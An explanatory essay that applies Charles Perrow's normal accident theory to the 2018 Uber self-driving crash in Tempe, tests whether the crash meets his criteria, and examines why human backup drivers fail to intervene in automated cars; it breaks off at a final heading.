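# Charles Perrow's normal accident theory and autonomous vehicle crashes

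## What is a normal accident, and what would make a car crash one?

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that the system's designers did not anticipate. The American sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and developed it in his book *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* (1984). He argued that some technologies will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because of the way their parts fit together. Safety researchers have since used the idea to explain crashes of automated cars, especially the one in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Whether the idea applies to cars depends on Perrow's exact definition, which is narrower than the phrase suggests.

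In the 1999 edition of his book, Perrow says that "normal" describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen. He writes, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" (excerpted in the blog post *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, 2022).

### Three Mile Island

Perrow was not a specialist in industrial accidents. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, a government commission asked him to help with its inquiry into Three Mile Island, and he concluded from the reports that the problem had deeper causes than faulty machines or careless operators.

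At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), an article on who takes the blame when automated systems fail, traces this to a clogged filter and to two maintenance workers who cut off the flow while trying to clear the blockage. The reactor shut itself down, as it should have, and emergency pumps started. But they were pumping against valves that staff had closed during maintenance two days earlier and never reopened. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.

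With no way for the heat to escape, pressure rose and a relief valve opened. It should then have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, while cooling water poured out for 140 minutes. They also had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so they inferred it from the level in a neighbouring tank, the pressurizer. Because the pressurizer was filling up, they thought the vessel had enough water and cut back the emergency water that the core needed. Part of the core melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

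Perrow counts four failures here: the cooling system, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading lamp. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that three of the four had happened before and that the staff would have easily handled any one of them on its own. All four came within the first thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a review written for a university course. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019).

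### Complexity and coupling

Perrow explains this vulnerability by two properties. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. It rises when unrelated parts sit close together, or when operators must infer the machine's state from indirect readings. One of his examples is a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi and tore its hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through to the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded, although nobody had designed a connection between the tank and the engine. Complexity also rises when one component serves several subsystems, since this allows a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several parts or safeguards at once.

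Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The process cannot wait, its steps run in a fixed order, and any buffer must be designed in because there is no time to improvise one. By the useful test in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, coupling is not tight if events unfold slowly enough for people to work out what is going on.

Perrow sorts whole industries by these two properties:

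| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams: a failure spreads, but people can see what failed | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft: a failure can spread before anyone understands it |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices: a failure is visible and people can work around it | Universities, research firms: surprises are common, but there is time to find a substitute |

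Only systems in the top right-hand cell, which have both properties, produce normal accidents. In these systems, people can face a problem they don't understand and have no time to work it out. A university has many unexpected interactions, but there is room to adjust, as when someone stands in for an absent teacher. A dam may be impossible to save once it starts to give way, but people understand what is happening.

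Perrow's chart does not include cars. Its "Motor vehicles" entry refers to the government agency, which he places beside the post office.

### Where Perrow draws the line

Perrow distinguishes two main kinds of accident, both of which begin with the failure of a part. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated sequence, as when a tyre bursts and the car leaves the road. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that neither the designers nor properly trained operators expected.

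System accidents are a small minority of accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents and the rest described lesser incidents. Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. Perrow writes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in every case. In the purest system accident, "no one did anything seriously wrong". Bourrier (2011), writing about the rival school of high-reliability research, also notes that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents.

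Three Mile Island itself may not pass so strict a test. Perrow reports in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant had left three auxiliary pumps out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal regulations. The sequence had also been partly foreseen. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced the same stuck valve and made the same mistake with the emergency water, though luckily the plant was at low power. Two months later, the regulator received a memo in which an engineer at another utility described the danger very accurately. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer tried for months to get a warning to other plants, but failed.

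Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterwards, because the industry produced thousands of reports and nobody could have known in advance which ones would matter. That seems a fair defence of an operator at four in the morning, but a less convincing one of the manufacturer, whose own staff had named the problem. Anyone who calls another accident "normal" therefore has to say who failed to anticipate the interaction, since the label may fit for the person at the controls but not for the company, or the reverse.

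### Safeguards that cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) argues that adding backups and alarms, the usual engineering response to a risk, can make matters worse, because every addition makes the system more complex and may create new categories of accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of his examples. Builders of the Fermi reactor in Michigan had added a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature that was not on the blueprints. In 1966 the piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

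Backups can also make people more confident that a system is safe. NASA launched Challenger in cold weather partly because its managers trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but both failed together.

Perrow classes the Fermi meltdown as a component failure accident, and he does not count Challenger as a normal accident either. A safeguard that backfires is a sign of complexity, but it is not enough to make an accident normal.

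### Objections and replies

There is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow defines both vaguely and gives an entire industry a single score, although engineers can build tightly or loosely coupled versions of the same system. They add that the scores predict accidents poorly. Perrow rates aircraft and nuclear weapons as highly prone to normal accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rates mining as much less prone to them, but it has a terrible safety record.

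Perrow has a good answer to the point about accident rates. His theory concerns system accidents, which are rare everywhere, and miners die mostly in component failure accidents. But if overall accident rates cannot count against the theory, it is hard to say what would. Perrow himself conceded that he may have judged some systems complex because they had system accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme drawn from the cases it explains. He later pointed to a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and, in his view, supported him. For cars, this seems to mean examining the particular vehicle's design without reasoning backwards from the crash.

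Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers raised a different challenge, arguing that accidents are not inevitable if some organisations can run hazardous operations without disaster. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams that had few accidents. They credited the record of these high-reliability organisations to training, constant attention to small failures, and a willingness to let front-line staff make decisions.

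Perrow's side has two replies. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and, Perrow reports, found the high-reliability account inadequate. Leveson and colleagues are less sure that this settles the debate, since one can read the same near misses as proof of luck or of sound defences. The second reply is stronger and comes from Dulac and colleagues, who criticise both camps. They point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, and that aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. By Perrow's definitions, these are not the systems he was worried about, so their safety record supports him if anything.

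Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises an objection that matters more for software. Reliability means each part does what its specification requires. Safety means the whole system avoids unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although no part of it failed. Its legs produced normal sensor noise as they unfolded. The software treated this noise as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. Perrow defines accidents in terms of failures, so his definition seems to exclude this case.

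Perrow's definition can probably include a crash caused only by an interaction that the designers overlooked. Design comes first on his list of things that can fail, ahead of equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. He had already written in 1981 that a normal accident may have a single source, provided that it leads to events nobody anticipated. But including such crashes loosens the notion of failure, because any overlooked interaction then counts as a faulty design.

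Leveson also finds Perrow too pessimistic. She and her co-authors argue that he treats backups as the main remedy, when engineers can often remove the hazard or choose a simpler design. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and he later told IEEE Spectrum that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had once thought.

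### From reactors to cars

Perrow was writing about technologies that can kill hundreds of people at once, which a car cannot do. His most drastic advice, to abandon some technologies altogether, rests on this potential for catastrophe and so does not apply to a single vehicle. His definition of a system accident still applies, because it sets no minimum number of deaths. He applied it to ship and aircraft accidents with modest tolls, and he even used complexity and coupling to explain an ordinary bad morning involving coffee, a loaned key and the buses. He also counted bystanders as a class of victims separate from operators and passengers, and a pedestrian belongs in that class.

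The kind of automated car also matters. With driver assistance, the car may steer, brake or keep its distance, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and has to watch the road. In a test car with a backup driver, the automated driving system (the sensors and software that steer, brake and accelerate) does the driving, and someone sits at the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. This was the arrangement in Tempe. A driverless car has nobody on board with that job. The boundaries between these types are not sharp, and Elish treats automation as a spectrum, citing a scale with ten levels.

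In Perrow's terms, a human driver is both a part that can fail and a buffer that can stop a software fault from causing a collision. Without a driver, the designers have to build in any slack they want the car to have.

A crash of any of these cars would have to pass the following tests to count as a normal accident:

1. Several failures contributed, and none of them would have caused the crash alone. Flaws in the design count as failures.
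2. The failures interacted in a way that the designers had not anticipated. If the company foresaw the sequence and accepted it, the crash was closer to what Perrow in 1981 called a "calculated risk".
3. For some critical period, the people responsible for the car could not see or understand what was happening. Perrow says that this holds generally, not always.
4. The coupling was so tight that nobody had the time or the means to stop the sequence once it had begun.
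5. The separate failures were ordinary ones. Perrow withheld the label where designers or managers had made large, avoidable mistakes, although he was more lenient with Three Mile Island.

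## Was the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe a normal accident?

The Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The system had been driving for 19 minutes, and the backup driver was looking away from the road until about a second before impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

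### The last 5.6 seconds

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended on how the object had moved and on the goal that the software assigned to its class. For instance, the software usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

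Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's past movements. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. It did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
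|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
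| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |

The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph over this period, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

By the time the system detected the emergency, it could no longer steer around Herzberg. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point, called action suppression, to stop the car from braking violently for false alarms. The backup driver got no warning that the delay had begun. After the delay, Uber let the software brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, leaving hard braking to the driver. The driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

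The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had both switched off whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. This possible interference between two safety systems is the kind of interactive complexity Perrow described.

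### What the lost second cost

A rough calculation shows how much the delay reduced the room to brake. Suppose that the car travels at a steady 39 mph (17.4 m/s), its actual speed at impact, until it brakes, covering about 17 metres each second, and that its braking reaches Uber's limit of 7 m/s² instantly. The impact speed *v* then follows from *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*, where *u* is the initial speed, *a* the braking rate and *d* the distance left.

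- Braking from 1.2 seconds out, with 20.9 metres left, gives an impact at about 7 mph.
- Braking from 0.2 seconds out, with 3.5 metres left, gives an impact at about 36 mph.

The real loss was probably smaller. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph when the system recognised the emergency, and the same calculation with the recorded speeds gives about 18 and 37 mph. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With that cap, a car travelling at a steady 39 mph that started braking 1.2 seconds away from impact would still have hit at about 29 mph.

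Removing the delay alone would probably not have made the car brake hard, because the collision was already unavoidable within Uber's limits and Uber did not let the software brake hard just to soften an impact. The delay and the braking rule therefore have to be judged together.

### Where Perrow's theory fits

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, uses Perrow's theory to explain part of the crash. Macrae, who studies organisational risk, coded 48 public documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. The coding produced five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (gaps in what people knew or learned) and cultural. Perrow's complexity and coupling supply only the structural one, in which Macrae finds four patterns:

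- **Disruption amplifiers** turn a small problem into a bigger one. A person crossing a road is an ordinary event, but action suppression gave it a second to become an emergency that was harder to escape.
- **Failure cascades** carry a fault from one function to the next. Wrong classifications led to wrong path predictions, which ruled out early braking, and Uber's braking rules then ruled out late braking.
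- **Vigilance dependencies** arise when safety relies on someone paying attention at every moment, as Uber relied on its backup drivers.
- **Test permeabilities** let unproven software onto public roads. Uber could put a new version on the street without first putting it through a defined set of track tests.

The amplifiers and cascades are close to Perrow's ideas. Test permeability is less close because it concerns how easily a flawed program gets onto the road, not what happens after something goes wrong.

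Perrow's theory supplies one of the five sources of risk, but the categories overlap, so it does not necessarily explain a fifth of the crash. Macrae also treats action suppression as a technological risk, since it muted the response to a hazard, and as an organisational one, since the driver got no warning of it. But most of the evidence about why the car was on the road in that condition falls outside the structural category, and complexity and coupling are not needed to explain it. According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber's cars needed human intervention every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash. Staff took days to review some near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. In November 2017 Uber set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and it disabled emergency braking a few days later.

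### The case for a preventable failure

Jaywalkers were a known hazard. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and backup drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber trained its drivers to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software was not designed to expect them.

Uber deliberately limited the system's braking because it expected false alarms, and it left emergencies to the driver. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay before braking may be reasonable in an experimental system, but it concludes that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

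Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Staff had no authority to halt testing if they saw a problem, according to press reports cited by Macrae. A few days before the crash, a worried manager reportedly advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

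Volvo's own braking system would probably have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk with the system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly before Uber's system recognised the emergency. However, Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the NTSB concludes only that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with an XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

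Uber fixed these problems within nine months. It dealt with the radar interference, removed the delay, and changed the software to keep an object's path history and to expect jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

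The NTSB named the backup driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it nearly always works. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

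### Foreseeable parts, unforeseen combination

A defender of Perrow's theory can reply that Uber foresaw the individual problems but not how they would combine. The software's changes of classification would have mattered much less if it had kept its record of Herzberg's past movements, which showed her walking steadily across the road. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted the crossing even without a rule about jaywalkers.

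These errors changed the effect of the braking rules. The sensors had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds, yet the system treated her as a sudden emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A delay meant to guard against false alarms then held back its response. The NTSB does not report that anyone at Uber had foreseen this chain of events. Landsberg's remark seems right about the general danger of an inattentive driver, a dark road and a pedestrian, but less so about what happened in the software.

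This reply explains the software's failure better than it explains the death. Uber knew that an experimental system would make mistakes. It did not need to predict this particular one, because Volvo's brakes or an attentive driver could have prevented the collision whatever the software got wrong.

### Other ways to analyse the crash

Some researchers study the crash without asking whether it was inevitable. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) compare eight methods of accident analysis by applying each to the Tempe crash. Normal accident theory appears in their history of the field but is not one of the eight. They recommend AcciMap, a chart of the decisions and events behind an accident at every level, from the equipment and the road up to government policy. *Actor Map and AcciMap* (Stanton and Salmon) uses it to shift attention from the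 driver and the pedestrian to the wider influences without which the collision would not have happened.

The comparison favours AcciMap somewhat. Stanton and colleagues scored the methods themselves and, as they acknowledge, took many of their criteria from Jens Rasmussen, who created AcciMap. Still, AcciMap covers factors that complexity and coupling leave out, such as Arizona's decision not to require an application from companies that tested with a driver on board. One of Rasmussen's principles, that events that would do little harm separately can be catastrophic together, also resembles Perrow's idea, but it does not include Perrow's further claim of inevitability.

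Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the engineering approach of Nancy Leveson, Perrow's critic, to AI. Dobbe's example of a car crash is a Tesla that drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016, but the approach also suits Tempe. It holds that any controller, human or automated, needs a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate model of the process it controls. Uber's system fell short on all four:

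- **Goal:** no rule required the car to slow down for an object that it could not identify.
- **Power to act:** Uber had restricted its braking.
- **Feedback:** it discarded Herzberg's past movements.
- **Model:** it made no allowance for jaywalkers.

This analysis suits the Tempe crash because, as with the Mars Polar Lander, nothing broke. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the software largely did what its designers had specified. The analysis also makes the crash look more preventable, because engineers could have required the car to slow down for unidentified objects near its path without foreseeing this particular sequence of events.

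### Applying the tests

The Tempe crash meets one of Perrow's conditions for a normal accident, because several failures contributed and probably none of them would have killed Herzberg alone. The software's misclassifications of her would have done little harm if the driver had been watching the road or Volvo's automatic emergency braking had been on.

The evidence is mixed on whether the interaction was unanticipated. Uber probably did not foresee how changing classifications, lost path history and the braking delay would work together. But it chose the braking limits knowingly and relied on the driver to make up for them, which is closer to what Perrow called a "calculated risk".

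One test of a normal accident is whether the people responsible were unable to see or understand what was happening, and the Tempe crash mostly fails it. The driver could not see the software's changing classifications, but she did not need them, because the danger was visible through the windscreen. The NTSB found that the street lighting was sufficient and that nothing blocked her view, and it estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were watching their instruments, but the readings were misleading.

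The coupling was tight only at the end, and Uber's design left the earlier slack unused. When the driver looked up, about a second before impact, it was too late to avoid the collision. But the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and full braking at any point in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Even delaying the car slightly might have been enough, since Macrae reports that police calculated she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear.

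The Tempe crash clearly fails the requirement that the failures be ordinary. Uber tested an experimental system at up to 45 mph, at night, with no safety plan and with Volvo's emergency braking switched off. These are large, avoidable mistakes of the kind that led Perrow to exclude Bhopal and Challenger from his normal accidents. The excuse Perrow made for the missed warnings before Three Mile Island does not apply to Uber either, because its own training course included jaywalkers.

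By Perrow's definition, the Tempe crash was not a normal accident. It was a preventable organisational failure that began with something like a system accident inside the software. It may have been a normal accident from the standpoint of the engineers who designed the tracking and braking rules, if they could not reasonably have foreseen how these would interact, but not from that of the company, which knew that the software would sometimes fail and had removed or weakened the safeguards that could have stopped the car when that happened.

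## Why do human backup drivers fail to step in?

Uber limited its software's braking, assuming the backup driver would handle emergencies. The company told her to keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, watch the road and the car's behaviour, and log unusual events on a tablet. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing showed her that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg. According to the NTSB, Uber also expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. A driver who noticed Herzberg would therefore still have had to work out whether the car was about to brake by itself, and waiting to find out would have left less time to stop.

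In Perrow's terms, a backup driver is supposed to provide slack. Uber's design gave her control so late that very little slack remained.

### How long a takeover takes

| Event | Seconds |
|---|---|
| From Uber's alarm to the impact | 0.2 |
| From the driver looking up to the impact | About 1 |
| Time an attentive driver would have had to respond | 2 to 4 |
| The same driver's response to an alert 19 minutes earlier | 3 |
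| Non-critical takeovers in an earlier study | 1.9 to 25.7 |

The last row comes from a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). The drivers in that study faced no emergency, and people react faster when they see danger. But even the quickest of them needed more than nine times as long as the warning Uber's alarm gave. The alarm probably made no difference in Tempe, because the driver had already looked up when it sounded.

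The fourth row is more informative because it shows that the same driver could respond to a warning. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging, but Uber's software gave her no useful warning before the crash.

Drivers who are paying attention often act without waiting for the system to hand over control. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars with driver assistance. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still engaged. Even so, the danger often grew at first. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5 per cent of these the two came closer to colliding in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system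 disengaged. The data include only takeovers that happened, so they don't measure how often drivers miss a hazard altogether.

### How complacency develops

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching, since even a motivated person cannot keep it up for long when almost nothing happens. They also get worse at taking over, because skills fade without practice. When the machine does fail, the situation is probably unusual, so the person needs more skill than before and must first work out what is going on.

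Backup drivers become complacent because the machine performs well and checking it rarely turns up a problem. They check less often and give more attention to other things. Nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that the checks were unnecessary. When the machine does fail, the driver is likely to be looking or thinking elsewhere.

In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system checked for faults. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at noticing the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than if it varied. But they noticed failures well when monitoring was their only task.

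In their 2010 review of research on complacency, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it. Complacency therefore looks more like a reasonable way to divide attention that occasionally goes badly wrong than like laziness.

### Evidence from recent driving studies

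Recent results are more mixed than this account suggests. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports an experiment in which 22 people made five drives with partial automation. They looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time, and this share did not rise significantly from drive to drive. But their glances away tended to get longer until the fifth drive, when they shortened again. Longer glances are more dangerous even if the total time spent looking away stays the same, because a hazard can appear and become unavoidable during a single glance.

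Even an attentive driver may miss the signs that an automated system is about to make a mistake. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 video clips of automated cars doing something abnormal, such as weaving in their lane or braking sharply. They recruited more than 400 people online to judge such scenes, and report that two-thirds failed to recognise the risk beforehand. The participants were watching clips and could not feel the car move, so the figure may not apply to real driving.

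*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes reported to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between July 2021 and June 2025. In 38 of them, a car with a backup driver ran into an object, a person, an animal or a parked vehicle ahead. The automated system was still engaged at impact in 21 of these. Many of the obstacles, such as debris on the road, were hard to see or avoid. The records cover only crashes that happened, so nobody knows how many similar ones the drivers prevented.

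### What the Tempe driver was doing

The NTSB used the camera inside the car to measure where the driver looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes or so she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue during the previous lap.

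Accounts differ on what she was looking at. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet logged no input from her at that time, and the video shows her placing a phone in the console before the drive. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and was reading work messages on her company phone.

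The camera could not see the phone in the console, so the streaming records alone do not prove that she was watching. But in both accounts, she looked away from the road for seconds at a time. Which account is true matters more for assigning blame than for explaining why she failed to step in, because if she was reading work messages, Uber's own messages were distracting her.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made logging easier and that the change would let it run more cars. The Tempe driver began training as the second person and switched to working alone that October.

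Uber could have checked on her, since every car had a camera facing the driver. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

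### Private owners and Avride's backup drivers

Owners of cars with driver assistance have much the same task as backup drivers, but they are neither trained nor paid for it. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, another Tesla on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

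Expertise does not seem to protect people. Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained backup drivers to intervene. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Krikorian (2026) describes crashing his own Tesla with his children on board. He was using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision. At first he used it only on highways, but after it worked well on a smaller road, he began using it there routinely. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked and the car slowed unexpectedly. He took over, and the car hit a wall.

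Krikorian had his hands on the wheel and knew about complacency, but writes, "I got lulled anyway." His essay is weak evidence about the cause of the crash, because his memory of it is hazy and he does not know what the software did, but it is better evidence of how trust builds up in someone who knows the danger. He also reports that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system hands back control, although their hands may move much sooner.

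Crashes involving Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas, suggest that attention is only part of the problem. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation on 6 May 2026, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a backup driver in the driver's seat. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead or hit stationary objects, causing property damage and one alleged minor injury.

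In August, Avride reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could steer suddenly towards a vehicle in the next lane, leaving the backup driver with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". This explanation is plausible for the sideways manoeuvres, where even an alert person might have had too little time, but less convincing for the stationary objects, which a driver could often have seen coming. Avride has since restricted lane changes and added a collision warning for its drivers.

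### What monitoring and a second person can do

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. How much these systems help depends on their settings. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects a warning when a driver looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The Ford cars in the NTSB's 2026 investigation allowed drivers to look away for five seconds.

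The difference between a three-second and a five-second limit would have been large in the Tempe crash. The driver began her last look down about six seconds before impact, so a three-second limit would have set off the alarm about three seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, the car had to begin full braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That would have left the driver roughly one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake, which is barely enough. A five-second limit would have set off the alarm when she was looking up anyway.

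An alarm would have helped more by changing the backup driver's behaviour earlier. With a three-second limit, it could have sounded up to seven times in the last three minutes before the crash, and a supervisor would probably have learned about her habits weeks before.

Driver monitoring systems can also miss distraction. In February 2024, a Ford using hands-free driver assistance hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the other driver. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He got two warnings, the second eight seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4 seconds or less each time, and every glance reset the warning timer. In a crash in Philadelphia a week later, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position,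 the camera classified someone looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Both faults are fixable, and the NTSB has asked for US rules that would require better systems. But even a camera that tracked the eyes perfectly would not detect a driver who was looking at the road while thinking about something else.

A second person in the car can notice a hazard, and their presence discourages the driver from picking up a phone. Uber's old arrangement offered only some of this protection, because the second person spent part of the time looking at a laptop. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made the person in the passenger seat a second lookout as well as a note-taker, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The lookout still has to warn the driver, who then needs time to react, so a lookout is more useful against a slowly developing hazard, like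 the one in Tempe, than against a sudden swerve like Avride's. Two people who have watched the same car perform well for weeks may also both stop expecting it to fail, which would be a common-mode failure.

### Is complacency a structural failure?

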